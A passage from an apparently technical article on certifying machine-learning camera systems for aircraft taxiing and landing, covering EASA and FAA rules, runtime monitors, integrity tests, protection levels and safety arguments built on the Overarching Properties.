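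After training, developers measure the network's performance on the independent test set. EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the network could do on new data, and evidence that it still works reliably with noise and in unusual conditions. The available limits are far too loose for the taxiing targets, so most of the evidence would have to come from testing.

To save memory on the aircraft's computer, developers often store each of the trained network's weights in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the 256 available values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.004. A truck that scored just above the detection threshold on a workstation could then score just below it on the aircraft. EASA requires developers to document such changes, show that the network performs as well afterwards, and reassess it if they later change the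 hardware.

EASA replaces traceability from code to function with traceability from the finished network to its data and training. If the interpreter overlooks a snow blower, an investigator could find out which version was on board and whether its training set contained any snow blowers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects extra safety measures when developers can't fully explain a network's internal logic.

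Several of these objectives directly address failures that occur without a hardware fault or software bug. The operating domain defines whether the system must work in low sun, the data requirements determine whether the network is trained on it, and the independent test measures how often the network makes errors in it. Robustness tests check whether small changes to the input cause wrong answers. The rules on converting the network and tracking versions are also necessary, but they mainly catch development mistakes, and even a perfectly converted network can miss a truck at sunset.

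The example of the passing buses shows a gap between the two kinds of objectives. ONERA's visual odometer doesn't use machine learning, so learning assurance does not apply to it. DO-178C does apply, but a developer could follow both sets of rules and never test the odometer beside traffic unless the system engineers question the assumption that most points are stationary. Authorities should require an operating domain and representative test data for geometric vision as well as for machine learning.

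### Where the error rate goes

Even a network that meets every learning objective will sometimes be wrong, and the safety assessment has to account for those errors. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation on the seventh draft, describes a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Sensors, processors and other supporting hardware have random failures as usual.

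The presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. The requirement itself therefore includes an error rate, and a network that stays within it counts as correct. This is a reasonable way to decide whether developers have finished their work, but it could mislead safety engineers. Suppose the interpreter has to detect 99.9% of vehicles and does so, and the aircraft meets ten vehicles an hour. The interpreter then misses one every 100 hours. If every miss led to a major failure condition, the rate would be 1,000 times the limit, although the network would be correct and qualified. Someone has to enter that rate in the fault tree. Durand and colleagues do this for their runway detector by giving it both DAL C and a limit of 10⁻⁴ missed runways per approach.

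The FAA seems closer to this approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process over the finished network. In meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and provide evidence. The last column applies these characteristics to the taxiing system, using invented figures.

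| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement for the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected output in the data | Boxes overlap the labelled vehicles by at least 80% |
| Behaviour | Output inside and outside the operating domain | In falling snow, which is outside the domain, the output is marked invalid |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | At most one vehicle in 10,000 missed |
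| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence, from 30,000 independent encounters with no miss |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | A 1% change in brightness moves a box by at most two pixels |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Pictures for every permitted sun angle and type of pavement |

Of the six characteristics, expected error is the one engineers use in a fault tree, after converting it to a rate per hour. The other five, which are much easier to state than to prove, help an authority decide whether to believe that figure.

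### The rules in December 2026

None of the European material is final. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 contains the learning assurance objectives, and its worked examples include an automatic-taxi system developed with Boeing. EASA warns in the paper that it is not definitive or detailed guidance. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply the objectives to individual projects through special conditions, or through certification review items, which record what it expects from the applicant. Britain has taken a similar route with the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, which concludes that the current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

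EASA's concept paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that teams with them (Level 2). In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, "advanced automation" (EASA, 2026). At Level 3, the person responsible may be at a remote site or absent altogether. An aircraft that taxis unsupervised would fall under Level 3. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

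Even with a wider scope, EASA may not approve the most critical uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its initial policy, which excludes machine-learning components at DAL A or B and accepts only offline supervised learning, where developers train the network on labelled data before it enters service. EASA also refuses to lower a component's level just because it is part of a larger system. An applicant copying the runway-sign reader would therefore need to persuade the agency that two dissimilar networks and a monitor justify a lower level. The policy also excludes the ONERA interpreter, which is at DAL B.

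The first of EASA's two rule proposals, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written to match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second, for particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. EASA's list of recent work for the September conference includes the first proposal and the new concept paper, but not the second proposal.

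The industry standard is late as well. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA had already worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without them.

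The first issue will apply only up to DAL C, so an applicant can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level. It also covers only networks that have finished learning from labelled data, and leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is assessing in separate reports. A developer could therefore follow the whole standard without considering the misleading board beside the taxiway.

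The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing processes wherever they work and to begin with uses where a mistake would do little harm. New questions go into an issue paper, in which the FAA and the applicant agree on how to show compliance. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at DAL D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this a pathfinder, but choosing an altitude involves a few numbers that engineers can list and check, which they can't do for the images from a camera on a taxiway.

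The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI, which fits the evidence available. If the network on each aircraft adjusted its own weights, the fleet would soon contain hundreds of different networks, none of which the authority had approved.

Manufacturers could still collect pictures in service, retrain the network on the ground and submit it as a new version. Each version would need its own evidence, but an existing fleet could run the new version in the background and collect that evidence quickly. A company with one test vehicle has no such fleet, so the first version will be the hardest to approve.

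## Detecting failures in flight

A vision function that is wrong too often on its own may still be acceptable if its errors can be detected and rejected. The ONERA targets allow this because they apply only to undetected errors. Designers therefore add runtime monitors, which check the vision system during flight and reject results that look unsafe.

### Three places to check

Boniol and colleagues describe checks on the input, on the algorithm's internal values and on its output.

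Input checks measure brightness, contrast or blur before the algorithm runs. They work best on the part of the picture that matters, such as the taxiway. If glare clips a patch of 40 by 30 pixels, enough to hide a distant truck, the average brightness of a million-pixel picture rises by only about 0.2 steps out of 255, but counting clipped pixels along the taxiway would reveal the patch. Scoring the quality of a whole image takes a lot of computing, so developers of visual odometers usually run the odometer first and then check whether it has found enough points.

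The software can check its internal values for signs of failure. For example, it can test whether the points it uses to calculate position are spread across the picture, since 300 points crowded into one corner give a poor position. It can also check whether the position calculation has converged. In a neural network, the internal values are the numbers that pass between layers.

Output checks compare the result with an inertial unit, a satellite receiver or the known shape of a runway. They are the best defence against the error caused by the passing buses. The other checks miss this error because the picture is sharp and the odometer has plenty of points. An output check catches it because the odometer shows a parked aircraft suddenly moving sideways at 5 metres per second, while the accelerometers have measured no matching acceleration.

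| Check | Overexposure | Unfamiliar scene | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Usually caught, if the software looks for clipping in the right area | Caught only if the picture as a whole looks unusual | Rarely caught, since the change may be tiny or look like a poster |
| Internal values | Often caught in the odometer, less reliably in a network | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught, unless the attacker has allowed for the check |
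| Output | Catches a wrong position, but not a hidden truck | Catches a wrong position, but not an overlooked snow blower | Catches a wrong position, but not a vehicle that a pattern hides |

None of the output checks can catch a false report that the taxiway is empty. The result is plausible, and data from an inertial unit or a satellite receiver cannot show that it is wrong.

Boniol and colleagues mention a check for adversarial inputs. It runs the network on the original picture and on a smoothed copy with fewer brightness levels, and rejects the picture if the answers differ a lot. The smoothing may remove a faint pattern, but it would not remove a large poster. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for a pattern that works on both versions.

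### Measuring how unusual a picture is

An out-of-distribution score measures how far a picture lies from the training data. The simplest version counts standard deviations from the training average. If training pictures have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, a picture with a brightness of 200 scores 4.

Combining several properties works better. Let *a* and *b* be the scores for brightness and contrast, and ρ the correlation between them in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance *d* is given by

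d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose brighter pictures usually have more contrast, with a correlation of ρ = 0.8. A picture two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. A hazy picture that is equally bright but two standard deviations below average in contrast has a distance of 6.3, although neither value is alarming on its own. Researchers also apply this distance to a network's internal values.

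Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a small runway detector:

- The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude lie within a normal approach, using the sort of data a satellite receiver and an inertial unit provide.
- The second checks the picture's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges against the ranges in the training data.
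- The third checks values from the network's last internal layer against the ranges that accompanied correct detections in training.

They trained the detector on synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. By their strict standard for locating the runway, it was wrong on 20.2% of them. Their figures give these rejection rates:

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Right results rejected |
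|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Picture properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected pictures at random would reject equal shares of right and wrong results, so the first two did hardly better than chance here. The first, though, is meant to reject pictures from outside the operating domain even when the detector gets them right. With all three running, the error rate among accepted pictures fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues rightly emphasise that the monitors catch different errors, but they also acknowledge that such low availability is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

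The experiment also tested the second monitor on damaged pictures, which it is meant to handle. On slightly brightened pictures, it rejected 85% of wrong results and 80% of right ones. It rejected all of the brightest pictures, which is sensible for washed-out images. It failed on medium frosted-glass blur, where it rejected a smaller share of wrong results (16%) than of right ones (22%). The network-value monitor caught 34% of the errors on the brightest pictures but only 6% on the noisiest. It depends on the same network that the noise disrupts. The experiment did not include local glare or adversarial inputs.

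### A landing network that reports its own uncertainty

A network can also estimate how wrong each answer might be. Researchers at Stanford and Airbus' Acubed combined such estimates with a check on the runway's shape in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025).

The study used 10,093 training and 1,261 validation pictures from LARD, the public runway dataset, labelled with the four corners of the runway. Software first cut out a 224-by-224-pixel square containing the runway, so the study assumes something else has already found it. For each corner, the network assigns a probability to every cell of a coarse grid and takes the weighted average of the cell positions. If two neighbouring cells have probabilities of 70% and 30%, the estimated corner lies three tenths of the way from the first to the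 second. This method gave average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels with three standard networks, against 1.5 to 10.6 pixels with a conventional output layer. All versions processed 30 to 60 pictures a second on a laptop.

The network also gives a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. Nobody can label a picture with the right σ, so it has to come from the training loss. For one coordinate, the standard form is

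loss = error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the error is 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 for σ = 1, 1.2 for σ = 2 and 1.5 for σ = 4. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the error on similar pictures.

Uncertainty estimates are calibrated if about 68% of errors are smaller than one σ and 95% are smaller than two. Valentin and colleagues checked this for the smallest of the three networks. Its typical σ was about one pixel, and its estimates were well calibrated but slightly overconfident. The researchers suggest increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

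They don't rely on σ alone, because a network can be confident and badly wrong on an unfamiliar picture. Their second check comes from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite receivers use to find faulty signals. It needs more measurements than unknowns. Suppose three sensors put an aircraft 2.0, 2.2 and 5.2 metres from the centreline, each with a σ of 0.5 metres. The best single estimate is their average, 3.13 metres. The test adds up the squared disagreements:

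sum of ((measured − expected) / σ)² = 25.7

With three measurements and one unknown, two measurements are spare. The chance that ordinary noise gives a sum above *T* is then e^(−*T*/2). Here that is about 3 in a million, so the software rejects the result. If σ were 1 metre, the sum would be 6.4 and noise would exceed it 4% of the time, so the software would probably accept the result.

The four runway corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns, which again leaves two spare. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and tests the differences in the same way. (The paper's printed algorithm seems to have the accept and reject decisions reversed, so anyone implementing it should follow the text.)

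On the validation pictures, the sums closely followed the theoretical curve. The researchers then simulated an error they had seen, in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits a runway that much shorter than the real one, and the faulty cases were clearly distinct from the normal ones.

This is good evidence of detection for one large, simulated error. The validation is weaker than it looks because the researchers split the pictures at random, so the same runways could appear on both sides of the split. Dario and colleagues divided the same dataset by runway to avoid this. Calibration also matters a great deal in the tail of the error distribution. If a threshold is set to give one false alarm in 100,000 tests, errors 20% larger than stated would raise the number of false alarms to about 34.

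The most serious limit is that the test can miss correlated errors. If all four corners shift 10 pixels to the right in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the shift looks almost exactly like an aircraft pointing 0.6 degrees further left, so the sum stays near zero and the test passes. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets worse as errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated ones.

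### How wrong an accepted position can be

A position can pass the test and still be too inaccurate to use. Satellite navigation handles this with a protection level, a limit that the true error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability, even if the test has missed a fault. If the protection level is larger than the operation can tolerate, the system signals that it is unavailable.

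Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, worked out the equivalent for runway corners:

protection level = slope × λ + k × σ

The slope is the position error, in metres, that the worst possible fault causes per unit of disagreement it adds to the test. λ is the disagreement at which the test detects faults reliably enough, and the last term allows for ordinary noise. With their settings, λ is about 7 and k about 4.6.

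In a simulation with one-pixel noise, an aircraft 1 kilometre from a runway 50 metres wide had a protection level of more than 400 metres along its track. At 2 kilometres it was over 700 metres, and the sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 metres. With protection levels that large, the system could barely guarantee that the aircraft was lined up with the runway.

Two changes lower these levels substantially. Using 30 points along the runway instead of four corners cut the level along the track to below 26 metres at 1 kilometre. Taking the aircraft's orientation from another instrument cut the sideways and vertical levels at 2 kilometres to about 2.5 and 6 metres. The second result assumes the supplied orientation is exact, but an error of 0.1 degrees would shift the estimated position by about 3.5 metres at that distance.

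With only four corners, the method covers a fault in one corner at a time. For any two corners, some pair of errors perfectly fits a different aircraft position. The 184-metre error moved two corners and was still detectable, but other errors in the same two corners would not be. Bruvik and colleagues also assume that each corner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Nobody has measured that rate, and glare at the far end of a runway would probably affect both far corners.

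Conformal prediction gives a different sort of limit, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the boxes that a detector draws around runways. In a simple version, engineers take 999 labelled pictures, measure how far each box would have to grow to contain the whole runway, and then enlarge each new box by the 990th smallest of those margins. The enlarged box will contain the runway in at least 99% of new pictures, provided they come from the same source as the 999. The 99% is an average over all pictures, so the box could still fail in most of those taken towards a low sun. A guarantee of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 labelled pictures.

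### How many errors a monitor may miss

Suppose a vision function errs once in 100 hours and the target allows 10⁻⁴ undetected errors per hour. The monitor may then miss

10⁻⁴ / 10⁻² = 1%

of the errors. The three monitors on the runway detector together missed 52%.

The 1% target applies to errors in service, which may have a different mix of causes from those in the test set. Suppose a monitor misses 0.5% of errors from blur and 20% of errors from glare. If glare causes 1% of the errors in the test set and blur causes the rest, the monitor misses 0.7% overall and passes. If glare causes 10% of the errors in service, the monitor misses about 2.5% and exceeds the target.

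Under the usual 3/*n* rule, showing that a monitor misses at most 1% of errors takes about 300 errors with none missed. At one error per 100 hours, collecting them takes about 30,000 hours, as long as testing the 10⁻⁴ target directly. Monitoring therefore makes the target easier to meet, but proving it takes just as long unless engineers create errors on purpose, for example by brightening or blurring images. They then have to argue that the algorithm fails on these images in the same ways as on real ones.

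Thys and colleagues make the same calculation for a camera-guided approach. They allow a total risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach for undetected position errors and reserve 4 × 10⁻⁸ for ordinary noise, which leaves 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for faulty landmarks. (Their article prints the last number as 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which doesn't fit the total.) Since they assume 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ faults per approach, the monitor may miss one fault in 1,000. If faults turned out to be ten times as common, it could miss only one in 10,000.

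### False alarms and go-arounds

A stricter monitor misses fewer errors but rejects more good results, and in the four-corner test the choice of threshold determines this trade-off. The size of a fault is the disagreement it adds, in the same units as λ.

| False alarms per test | Threshold for the sum | Missed faults of size 5 | Missed faults of size 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.8 | 8% | 0.04% |
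| 1 in 100,000 | 23.0 | 38% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 32.2 | 72% | 8% |

At 20 tests a second, even a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 produces a false alarm about every 80 minutes. The aircraft need not react to each one, because software can discard a single picture and use the inertial unit to track position until the next good picture. Waiting for ten rejections in a row would remove nearly all isolated false alarms, but it would take half a second, during which an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers 35 metres. It would not remove false alarms caused by a wet runway that looks odd for the whole approach.

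If the rejections continue, the aircraft needs a safe fallback. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but one on approach has to go around, which means climbing away and either trying again or diverting. It must be able to do this without the camera. A go-around also burns fuel, takes time and adds some risk.

Still, going around is much better than following bad guidance. In the risk budget that Thys and colleagues use, one undetected error in seven leads to an incident, but only one interruption in 2,000 does. The second figure depends partly on pilots being able to look out and finish the landing by eye, so it would not apply to an aircraft without a pilot or to one in fog.

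The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how often the aircraft needs the camera. Thys and colleagues use satellite navigation by default and switch to vision only when the satellite service fails. They allow for such a failure on one approach in 1,000, so they can accept a false alarm from the vision monitor on 3% of the approaches that use vision. An airline with 1,000 landings a day would then have about one interrupted approach a month, compared with 30 a day if it relied on vision for every landing.

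### Shared blind spots

The strongest objection to learned monitors is that they may fail on the same images as the network they monitor. In a simulated taxiing study, Chakraborty and colleagues trained five copies of the steering network from different starting weights and treated disagreement as a warning, but in some positions all five were wrong with high confidence.

The researchers trained their own monitor on pictures that lead the aircraft off the runway, and used conformal prediction to set its threshold so that it would catch at least 99.5% of them. The training pictures came from three runways, in the morning and at night. On a clear evening test at Newark, which was not one of the three, the monitor caught 98.1%, missing nearly four times as many as the target allowed. At San Francisco it caught 99.9%, but it rejected so many safe pictures that it was right only 70% to 72% of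 the time. It also missed failures caused by yellow lines, because no training runway had them. Chakraborty and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to new airports, but an aircraft in service will visit new airports, or at least repainted ones.

A check on the runway's shape isn't learned from images, but it too can pass a confident wrong answer. If the network picks out an adjacent parallel runway with the same length and width, all four corners fit the expected shape perfectly.

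### Simple monitors built the usual way

Engineers can answer both objections by making the monitor as different from the network as possible. For example, a few lines of code can check that the height estimated from the camera agrees with a radio altimeter, that the estimated position hasn't jumped further than is consistent with the inertial unit's measurements, and that the aircraft is within 50 metres of the intended runway's centreline according to its satellite receiver. The last rule would catch the parallel runway. Programmers can trace each rule to a requirement and test every branch, so this code can meet DO-178C even at DAL A.

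The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes a full design of this kind, called a runtime assurance architecture. In normal conditions, the aircraft is controlled by a complex function that nobody can fully verify. A simple monitor detects when the aircraft is approaching a safety limit, and a switch then transfers control to a simple recovery function. Developers build the monitor, switch and recovery function to conventional standards, and the safety argument depends on those three parts.

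The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, and the runway's edge is 10 metres from the centreline. If the monitor takes half a second to react and the aircraft brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft moves another 1.5 metres sideways before stopping. The monitor must therefore trigger when the aircraft is 8.5 metres from the centreline, or earlier to allow for errors in the monitor's position measurement. Chakraborty and colleagues tried a much gentler recovery that slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each rejected picture. At 25 pictures a second, the aircraft in this example would take 50 metres to stop. Even so, the set of starting positions from which their aircraft left the runway shrank by 42%.

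This architecture works well for position, where simple instruments can provide a second estimate. But a jammed satellite receiver can't check the camera, and jamming is one of the main reasons to have the camera. An attacker could also shine a light at the camera to trigger the monitor and force a go-around.

Obstacles are harder because an aircraft needs a second sensor to find a truck that the camera has missed, and the monitor should avoid using another neural network to interpret that sensor's data. A lidar could do this with a simple rule, such as stopping for anything solid more than 30 centimetres high within the braking distance. The rule doesn't depend on what the object is, so it works as well for a snow blower as for a truck. It would also stop the aircraft for thick spray or a cloud of steam, and the airline would have to accept those delays.

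## Arguing the case with Overarching Properties

By this stage an applicant has a hazard list, test results and some monitors, but must still persuade the authority that these make the aircraft safe enough. Neither DO-178C nor the first machine-learning standard offers a workable way to do this for a neural network at DAL B. An alternative, called the Overarching Properties, would have the applicant show that the product has three general properties and write out the reasoning as an argument for the authority to examine.

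### Three properties

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the definitions. Slightly reworded, they are:

- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour.
- Innocuity: if the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

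The desired behaviour is whatever the stakeholders need, including anything the safety assessment or regulations require. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of the desired behaviour, usually a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

Suppose everyone involved wants a taxiing aircraft to stop for trucks in any light. If the written requirements leave out low sun, the system lacks Intent. If they include low sun and the interpreter misses a truck in it, the system lacks Correctness. If the interpreter also reacts to things that are not in its requirements, such as an advertisement it mistakes for a sign, and this could cause the aircraft to take a wrong turn, the system lacks Innocuity. None of these problems requires a broken part or a bug. Holloway interprets the word "failure" as broadly as the FAA does.

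Foreseeable operating conditions cover "all known normal and abnormal conditions". The word "known" excludes circumstances that neither developers nor regulators are aware of. Holloway warns against dismissing conditions just because they seem improbable, and thinks people have more often underestimated the range of conditions than overestimated it. The exclusion matters a lot for cameras because, although low sun is a known condition, a line of tar repairs that looks like a centreline probably won't be known until an aircraft has followed it.

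The FAA started the work with an invitation-only workshop in December 2015, hoping to reduce the objectives in existing standards to a few general ones. When the group presented its three properties in Texas in September 2016, some people were enthusiastic and others furious. *Overarching Properties*, a summary by the consultancy Patmos, lists worries about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether anyone would save money. The group then spent most of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for checking whether a product has the properties. Case studies by a European research project found flaws in these criteria, so the group published the properties alone in 2019 and turned to structured arguments. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to write and assess these arguments.

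The properties still have no official standing. Holloway's document is not guidance, and it presents them as an additional route to approval; applicants who prefer DO-178C could still use it. According to Paul and colleagues, the FAA and NASA were only considering the properties in July 2026 as the basis for an alternative means of compliance.

Holloway also acknowledges that nobody has proved the three properties sufficient. The group challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but still should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the desired behaviour already includes everything the safety assessment and the regulations require, so a product with a dangerous flaw would lack one of the properties almost by definition. The difficulty is determining whether a particular product has all three.

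### Why ONERA prefers them for vision

Boniol and colleagues consider the Overarching Properties the right framework for computer vision because determinism, traceability and coverage are no longer requirements in themselves. An applicant who cannot trace part of a neural network to a requirement must instead show that the untraceable part does no harm. ONERA is not a neutral judge here, since by its own account it belonged to the consortium that developed the properties.

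The Overarching Properties also offer less relief than they appear to. Developers can already make vision software deterministic, and processing a single picture can execute all of a network's code, so of the three, only traceability is a real obstacle. Holloway's constraints on how an applicant may demonstrate the properties bring some of it back. A developer who works in tiers, from requirements down to code, must define a way to show that each tier is correct with respect to the one above. For a network, the tiers might be the requirements, the training data, the trained network and the program on the aircraft, and the step from data to network is the one nobody can inspect.

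Innocuity is easier to picture for the products it was written for, such as Holloway's example of a ready-made component with more functions than the aircraft needs. An engineer can list that component's spare functions and check each one, but can't make such a list for a network.

Boniol and colleagues go on to propose five families of activity:

- Describe the intended behaviour and the operating domain completely. For a learned function, the applicant must show that the test data sample the real world closely enough to include every significant situation.
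- Identify the hazards, including those that come from weaknesses in the algorithm, and build test sets that contain all of them.
- Develop functions that detect bad operation in service, and ways to limit the damage.
- Show that the algorithm meets its requirements and does nothing else unacceptable. This includes checking that small changes in the scene, adversarial ones among them, don't upset it, and that any internal loop finishes in a bounded time.
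- Find ways to convince users and authorities that the algorithm is doing the right thing, mainly by making it explainable.

Boniol and colleagues point out that the fifth does not follow from the Overarching Properties or from current standards. They add it because a user who misunderstands a complex system may respond wrongly. That is a good reason to explain a warning to a pilot, but a much weaker one when the aircraft taxis without a pilot.

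Turning the properties into a list of objectives goes somewhat against how they were meant to be used. Holloway insists that they are not like the objectives in DO-178C. But Delseny and colleagues conclude that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance, and see an opportunity to refine them into a specific set for machine learning.

### A runway-alignment system at DAL A

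A team from GE, sponsored by the FAA, made the most detailed attempt to apply the properties to vision. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), the team first wrote arguments for two networks that monitor the backup battery of a flight recorder, where a failure would have only minor effects. Their July 2026 report covers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft lined up with the runway after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. The team assumed DAL A to test the arguments hard. The report is research and, according to a notice inside it, "does not constitute FAA policy".

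The system would work like this:

1. Cameras on the nose and both wings each take a picture and reduce it to 128 grey values.
2. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, where an input filter rejects pictures that differ too much from the training data.
3. A small network, with about 2,300 adjustable numbers, calculates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error.
4. The flight management system receives all three results and decides on a correction, and the autopilot steers.

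Paul and colleagues list failure conditions at three levels. ANN stands for artificial neural network.

| Level | Failure condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of Lateral Steering | The aircraft can no longer steer itself along the runway |
| Whole system | Incorrect Lateral Steering | The aircraft steers the wrong way |
| Perception subsystems | Loss of Lateral Correction Data | All three subsystems stop supplying results |
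| Perception subsystems | Hazardously Misleading Lateral Correction Parameter | The combined result is dangerously wrong |
| Network | ANN Robustness Failure | Common noise or distortion, absent from the training data, leads to a wrong result |
| Network | ANN Out-of-Distribution | The input changes over time, for instance after a camera is recalibrated, so the filter rejects it and the network produces nothing |

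They class all six as catastrophic and say the list is not exhaustive. The filter therefore helps less than it would on a taxiway, where an aircraft without data can usually stop. Just after touchdown, an aircraft without steering may leave the runway. If glare made all three filters reject their pictures, the system would avoid one catastrophic condition but cause another.

The table has no separate entry for the most ordinary problem, a wrong answer to a clear image that is within the operating domain but wasn't in the network's training data. Paul and colleagues call this acceptable behaviour for a network, since nobody expects a network to be right every time. They still count it as a failure condition, because the aircraft responds to a wrong heading in the same way whether or not the network met its accuracy target. A wrong result from the right-wing network could make the combined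 result misleading, which could cause incorrect steering. They therefore define a failure condition of the network as any behaviour that can lead to a failure condition at a higher level.

This is a sensible definition, and it prevents the mistake of leaving a network's normal error rate out of the safety assessment because the network is "correct". It also means that errors have to be caught downstream of the perception subsystem. That subsystem relies only on its training data to interpret a new image of the runway, so it usually can't detect that its answer is wrong.

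### The three arguments

The main claim of each argument is that the network and its filter have one of the properties. The premises need supporting evidence, but Paul and colleagues do not prescribe what that evidence should be.

The premises for Intent are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. Another premise is that nobody uses the network outside the scope the stakeholders wanted.

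For Correctness, they concern the training process, the data for the final tests and the tests themselves. Engineers must check the network against its requirements after training and optimization, and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. The final test data must be separate from the development data, and the activities that use each set must also be separate.

The premises for Innocuity depart from Holloway's wording. Since nobody can pick out the parts of a network that the requirements don't call for, Paul and colleagues apply the property to the whole component:

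1. Anything the component does that could have an unacceptable impact is a failure condition.
2. The component's safety assessment has identified every failure condition.
3. Requirements on the component, or on the equipment downstream, mitigate every identified failure condition.
4. Therefore no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

The logic is valid, so everything depends on the second and third steps.

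### Whether the premises hold

Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that all failure conditions have been found. They also expect the operating conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes.

An applicant could get round this by listing effects instead of causes. A short list could then be complete, because an entry such as "The network reports a wrong heading" covers glare, snow, tar repairs and causes nobody has thought of. But the mitigation for each effect would have to work whatever the cause, including causes that affect all three cameras. Listing causes separately makes it easier to find a remedy for each one, but impossible to show that the list is complete. An unforeseen scene therefore undermines either the premise that the list is complete or the premise that the mitigations work.

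The sample mitigations do not fill the gap. For a robustness failure, the team required the training data to exercise "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that could affect the output. This excludes unknown variations and all deliberate ones. A board designed to mislead the network is still a failure condition under the team's own definition, which does not depend on motive. The danger is realistic, because Julian and colleagues drove a simulated aircraft off a taxiway by attacking a network of the same design.

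The requirement also applies to the training data but not to how well the trained network performs. A developer could include every known variation and still get a network that handles some of them badly. The team's own network was trained on plenty of night pictures but did far worse at night than by day.

The other mitigation is a requirement on the flight management system. It must announce a failure when the results from all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This should catch three channels that drift apart, but there are several things it would miss:

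- Three channels can agree on a wrong answer. If workers repaint a centreline five metres to one side and the old line still shows through, all three networks may follow the old one.
- Two wrong channels can agree with each other and disagree with the third. The three do not all disagree, so there is no announcement, and a majority vote would follow the wrong pair.
- The channels can disagree for nine cycles, agree by chance on the tenth, and start the count again.

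The delay depends on the length of a cycle, which the requirement does not specify. At 20 cycles per second, ten cycles take half a second, and an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time. The training pictures came at one per second. At that rate, ten cycles take ten seconds, and an aircraft moving at the same speed but pointed 2 degrees off would drift about 21 metres sideways before the announcement, almost to the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway.

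Even three independent channels might not be enough. If each gives a seriously wrong result on one landing in 10,000, the chance that at least two do so on the same landing is about

3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

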